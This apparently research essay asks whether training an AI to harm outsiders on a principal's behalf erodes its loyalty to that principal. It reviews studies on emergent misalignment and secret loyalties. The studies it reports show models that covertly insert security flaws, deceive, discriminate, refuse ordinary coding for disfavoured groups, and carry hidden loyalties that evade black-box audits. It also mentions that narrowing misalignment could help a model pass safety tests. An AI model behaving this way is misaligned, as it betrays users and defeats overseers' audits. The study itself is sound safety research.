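*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, describes the closest thing to a case of this in a widely used model. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned groups and places that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

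CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to R1 and varied an irrelevant phrase in the instructions about whom the code was for. R1 attempted each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, producing 30,250 responses. Another language model scored how vulnerable the code was. It identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy on 85 responses that a person also scored.

Without any such phrase, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. The rate for a Western open model was 16 percent, according to Lawfare, so R1's starting rate was not unusually high. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about one more vulnerable program in every 12. CrowdStrike's figure of almost 50 percent is the increase relative to the starting rate.

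That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The design implies about 250 responses for each version of the instructions. By a rough calculation, one or two of 120 harmless phrases would look at least this bad by chance. CrowdStrike also reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. A consistent effect across several related groups would be much harder to attribute to chance, but CrowdStrike does not give the rate for each group.

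Two other comparisons support the finding. CrowdStrike repeatedly asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe security flaws. In one, anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, whereas Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, R1 described Falun Gong as sensitive in its reasoning and laid out a detailed plan for the task, then refused in its final answer.

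CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have given it negative associations with certain names. Those associations could then have affected the code it writes, as a form of emergent misalignment. If so, training meant to control R1's political speech unintentionally changed its coding too.

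But CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause, and there are more ordinary explanations. R1 might have written worse code because it was also processing whether to help at all. Or it might have learned from its training text to associate small or persecuted organizations with amateur code. CrowdStrike also tested the phrase "run by the Islamic State", and a separate rate of flawed code for that phrase would help. If R1 also wrote worse code for the Islamic State, the cause might be general disapproval of the client and have little to do with Chinese politics.

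If the Tibet result is real, it also shows that trained hostility can badly miss its intended target. Chinese companies or public bodies probably run many of the industrial control systems in Tibet, so insecure code for those systems would harm the side that the political training was supposed to serve. The trigger was presumably the word "Tibet" in the instructions.

### Where the boundary falls

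A model can apply what it learned in one context to another that a person would consider different. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 unobjectionable examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as selecting farm animals for breeding. The share of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4 percent, depending on the model, to 29–51 percent.

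Even before the training, the models represented questions about choosing a cow and questions about choosing an employee similarly, though a person would see an obvious difference between them. The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. In a similar experiment on privacy, rewording the questions reduced the effect without eliminating it.

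Unlike training on the fish recipes, this training caused little harm elsewhere. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the models gave misaligned answers less than 2 percent of the time. So hostility could spread to similar groups or situations without making the model generally malicious. This would help a trainer pass safety tests, but the model could still be hostile to people who resemble the target.

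Bakman and colleagues also found a way to change where the misalignment appears. In the privacy experiment, adding good answers from the affected subject could eliminate it, while adding up to 4,000 examples of generally safe behavior, four times the number of original training examples, did not reliably reduce it. A trainer could similarly add examples of the model being kind to people who resemble the target group but don't belong to it. This would require knowing which people and situations the model treats as similar, and the Hitler experiment suggests that some of them would be hard to guess.

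A model that identifies its targets by resemblance can also miss members of the target group. The SPAR model, for example, hedged with Republicans only when the prompt named their party. A target could perhaps avoid such a model's hostility by not mentioning their group, while a bystander who used a word associated with that group would face all of it.

If trained hostility spreads to others who resemble its target, it could reach the principal, because few of the people and organizations an AI might deal with resemble the target as closely as the principal does. A company's main competitor is usually another company in the same business, and a politician's main rival is usually another politician.

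## Does hostility to outsiders weaken loyalty to the principal?

Hostility to outsiders might weaken loyalty to the principal, but no known experiment tests this. The main experiments on emergent misalignment show what can happen when a model learns to harm the person it is supposed to help. A partially loyal AI would instead learn to harm outsiders for its principal's sake. Researchers have reasons to expect this to make the model generally malicious, but also reasons to expect it to make the model a loyal partisan.

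### Insecure code for an unsuspecting user

Betley, Tan and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment* that they found the effect by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw the user didn't ask for, without warning them. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, and it answered no when the researchers asked whether it was aligned with human values.

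Betley and colleagues also built two comparison datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the model broadly misaligned in their tests. The second dataset is especially informative because it changes only the reason for writing the code. They conclude that the training data must implicitly carry malicious intent.

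The model's role also made a large difference. After training on insecure code, base models gave misaligned answers 58.2 percent of the time when the conversation format labeled the model as the assistant, but only 5.6 percent when it labeled the model as a second user. With secure code, the rates were 2.6 and 1.6 percent. Perhaps bad code looks like a betrayal when it comes from an assistant and a mistake when it comes from another user. But the word "assistant" may also bring to mind stories about AI systems that turn on people, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

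The teaching version was less safe than it first seemed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on it seven times and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they added a note to the same questions saying that the user was preparing class materials and that the request was for legitimate purposes only, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1 percent. One answer said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o trained on the teaching version reached only 0.3 percent.

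Nobody in the teaching examples is betrayed, so betrayal can't fully explain emergent misalignment. In the text that models learn from, people who insist that their purposes are legitimate may often be hiding bad intentions. The model might then have learned to go along with a dubious request.

### Who the victims are

The harmful datasets differ in subject but have similar victims:

| Training data | What the model learns to do | Victim |
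|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Supply flawed code without warning | The user, and perhaps people who rely on the software |
| Insecure code for teaching | Supply flawed code on request | Nobody, if the purpose is genuine |
| Bad medical advice | Give wrong or dangerous advice | The user, or someone in the user's care |
| Poisoned recipes | Put poison in fish dishes | The user and anyone who shares the meal |

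In every row with a victim, the model harms the person who asked for help and hides it from them. Harm, deception and betrayal therefore always occur together, and we can't tell from the results which of the three makes the model misbehave elsewhere. If a principal asked an AI to mislead a rival, the AI would harm and deceive the rival without betraying the principal. The poisoned recipes confined most of the misbehavior to one topic, questions about the sea, but they don't test whether it can be confined to people the model doesn't serve.

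Training data can cause broad misalignment even when it describes no harm to anyone. Li and colleagues also trained models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models gave misaligned answers too. So a model may be unsafe for its principal even if its training data contains no harm to the principal.

The user might also be one of the principal's targets. For example, a principal might deploy an AI that offers coding help to the staff of a rival company. Flawed code would then betray the user and serve the principal. The existing dataset doesn't mention any such principal, so the obvious reading is that the assistant is treacherous.

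Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide some evidence that harm to users and harm to outsiders are connected. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind, they calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

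After training on insecure code, the average shift for discrimination was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model now behaves badly every time. A model that had discriminated in 20 percent of its answers before training would do so in about 34 percent afterward. The standard questions for emergent misalignment did not detect this change, with a score of 0.00.

Training a model to betray users can also make it treat some groups of outsiders worse, even though the training examples mention no groups. Partial loyalty raises the reverse question of whether training a model to be hostile to outsiders weakens its loyalty to the principal.

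### The case for a malicious persona

Graham and colleagues suggested that a fine-tuned model takes on the character most likely to have written its training answers. If so, examples of an assistant doing harm may lead the model to play someone who harms people in general. This would put the principal at risk, because such a character has no reason to spare the person giving the orders.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for this inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. They compared each feature's activity before and after harmful training, then tested whether strengthening or weakening the features changed the model's behavior.

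A "toxic persona" feature had the most control over misalignment of 2.1 million features. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the harmfully trained versions behave better. Its activity also perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones in the main comparison. Several other important features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

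Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens these personas because they make the harmful training answers more likely. The personas then lead to other bad behavior. Some reasoning models rewarded for bad answers referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning.

A general change may also be easier to learn than a narrow one. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment fits the harmful training data better than narrow misalignment and is more robust to perturbation. A model can learn the narrow version, but only with an extra constraint during training. If the same holds for hostility to outsiders, training will tend to produce a model hostile to everyone, including the principal.

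*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) seems to conflict with this account, because it reports that models master the harmful task before they become broadly misaligned. If a model learned to write insecure code by becoming malicious, we would expect the malice to appear at least as early as the code. But the malice may already be present in a form that the usual questions don't detect. When Wang and colleagues made only 5 percent of a dataset harmful, the toxic persona feature became more active while the measured misalignment stayed at zero.

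The newest models may also be less prone to the problem. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen result may be misleading, because the training method reached only part of that model's unusual architecture. Gemma still became much more deceptive, with a shift of 0.425 on the deception questions. If half of its answers to those questions had been deceptive before training, about 71 percent would be afterward. That could harm a principal who relies on an AI's reports, even if the AI never said anything openly malicious.

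### Would training for surveillance make a model malicious?

Anthropic's military contracts prohibited the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The US Department of War objected, and on February 27, 2026, Anthropic was designated a "supply-chain risk". *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a LessWrong post, argues that training a model for these uses could make it less trustworthy everywhere else.

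The post includes a small test. Its researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets of 3,000 questions and answers each:

| Training data | Rate of emergent misalignment |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25% |
| Weak disregard for privacy | 0.25% |
| Strong disregard for privacy | 11.25% |
| Rash autonomous action | 0.00% |

The third row shows that training on careless privacy advice can make a small model broadly misaligned. It isn't good evidence about surveillance, though, because the training answers again gave advice that would harm the person asking, such as not to turn on two-factor authentication. A surveillance system would serve the government that runs it and harm the people it watches.

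The theory behind the post, that a model infers a character from its training answers, has the same gap. An assistant that secretly harms people may well be deceitful in general, but a government that orders surveillance knows about the surveillance. The AI would be keeping secrets from citizens but not from its principal, and plenty of people keep such secrets in their jobs without being disloyal to their employers.

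### The case for a loyal partisan

The same theory can also support the opposite prediction, because human text is full of soldiers, spies, lawyers and party activists who treat their own side well and their opponents badly. A model trained on examples of this behavior might learn to play one of these roles. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes the related point that loyalty to one's creators is common among the people and fictional characters in training data.

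Role inference would explain why the same code has such a different effect when the request is for teaching material instead of ordinary coding help. It would also fit a result from Wang and colleagues, who almost completely restored a misaligned model with 120 examples of secure code. If the harmful training had destroyed the model's good behavior, so few examples should not have brought it back.

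We can write the disagreement as a calculation. For each training example,

new odds of malicious to partisan = old odds × (chance that a malicious character acts this way ÷ chance that a partisan does)

Suppose a malicious character and a partisan start out equally likely. The malicious character betrays the person it serves half the time, and the partisan does so 1 percent of the time. One example of betrayal makes the malicious character 50 times as likely as the partisan. But if both characters harm outsiders half the time, an example of harm to an outsider leaves the odds unchanged. Five examples of faithful service when betrayal was possible would make the partisan about 30 times as likely as the malicious character.

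These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation, but the example shows why the insecure-code results are weak evidence about partial loyalty. Every harmful example in that dataset contains a betrayal, which is close to the strongest possible evidence against a loyal character.

The closest real case is probably a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to answer every request without teaching it to refuse harmful ones. Such a model will often help its user even when this harms someone else. Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o and found no general misalignment, which suggests that training can remove a model's safeguards for third parties without making it act against everyone. The result also counts against a warning in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that a defense ministry could accidentally create a deceptive saboteur by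 training a model to refuse less. The experiments in that paper used insecure code rather than training models to refuse less.

However, the helpful-only model still gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, and some of them harmed the user directly, such as one suggesting suicide to a vulnerable person who hadn't asked about it. Wang and colleagues think this was probably an unintended effect of the helpful-only training. The model is also only a rough stand-in for a partisan. Its developers removed safety-related requests from part of its training but never taught it to regard anyone as an enemy, so it is closer to indifferent than hostile.

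### Why a partisan might still turn on its own side

The calculation assumes that the malicious character and the partisan are clearly different, but human writing often mixes them. Fiction has many henchmen who are devoted to their leader and cruel to everyone else, including their own colleagues. A model trained to be cruel to outsiders could learn the cruelty more thoroughly than the devotion. In the SPAR experiment with tastes in fruit, training mostly on examples of disagreement made the model less agreeable even to like-minded users.

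Orders from the principal might not solve this. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, given under an instruction to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods and handle everything else truthfully and helpfully. When the instruction was present, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

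The instruction allowed one kind of bad behavior and ruled out the rest, but the rest appeared anyway. Similarly, a principal who orders an AI to mistreat only the principal's rivals might see other bad behavior whenever that order is in the prompt. The principal would be especially exposed to this behavior if the order is there every time they use the AI. But the experiment had no allies or enemies, so the model had no chance to learn that it should treat some people well.

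If a model learned real loyalty, that loyalty could limit the harm. The LessWrong post on schemer motivations points out that an AI devoted to a person's interests has to avoid what that person would find unacceptable. Even a ruthless leader usually wants some people and institutions to survive. But the post also notes that someone can try to instil loyalty, wrongly believe it worked, and hand power to an AI with a different goal. In that case the principal loses along with everyone else.

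### A loyalty is more than a trigger

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that researchers trained narrow hidden loyalties to a politician into open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, another LessWrong post, takes results like this as a sign that unwanted generalization may not be much of an obstacle. It finds little evidence so far that a model trained to favor Kim Jong Un, for example, would end up supporting authoritarian governments in general or become malicious in many settings.

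The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* separates secret loyalties from emergent misalignment because they serve a specific principal. That distinction seems fair for narrow loyalties, but it may not hold for broader ones. *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a summary by the same authors, describes two ways these loyalties vary. One is how often the loyalty is active, from only when a particular password is given to every conversation. The other is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed output to whatever it thinks would help the principal most.

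The narrowest kind of loyalty is hardly different from a fixed trigger. The model produces a certain response to a certain cue and doesn't need any general attitude toward the principal, so there is no such attitude for hostility to outsiders to weaken. The broadest kind requires the model to recognize the principal's interests in situations its training never covered, and to keep serving them when no instructions apply. A malicious persona could do much more damage to this kind of loyalty.

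According to the agenda, early work has produced only narrow versions, and it is an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. So the successful experiments involve only the narrow versions, where we would least expect hostility to interfere with loyalty.

### The same harm with a different victim

A better experiment would keep the harm identical and change only the victim. Every conversation could include a principal, whom the model serves, and an outsider. In two versions, the model would supply the same flawed code without warning the recipient, who would be the principal in one version and the outsider in the other. A control version would use secure code.

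The main result would be

damage to loyalty = misaligned answers to the principal after outsider training − misaligned answers to the principal after secure-code training

Suppose that training a model to harm the principal makes it give the principal misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, and that the secure-code rate is 1 percent. If training it to harm the outsider instead produces a rate of 18 percent, the model has probably become malicious in general. If the rate is 1 percent and the model still treats outsiders badly in new situations, the partisan account is right. A rate near 1 percent for everyone would mean that the model had learned little beyond writing bad code.

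In another version, the principal could ask for the flawed code. Comparing this with the version in which the model harms the outsider unprompted would show whether the request protects the principal, as the teaching requests partly protected users.

Small differences between versions of the training data can outweigh the effect of changing the victim. Li and colleagues found that rewriting training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average, even though the content stayed the same. All versions should therefore have the same format and length. The researchers should also test the models with prompts that resemble the training examples, since ordinary questions did not reveal most of the misalignment in the teaching version, and they should measure deception and discrimination separately. Domingues and colleagues trained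 each model only once on each dataset, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Training several times on each version would show whether a difference between victims is larger than that variation.
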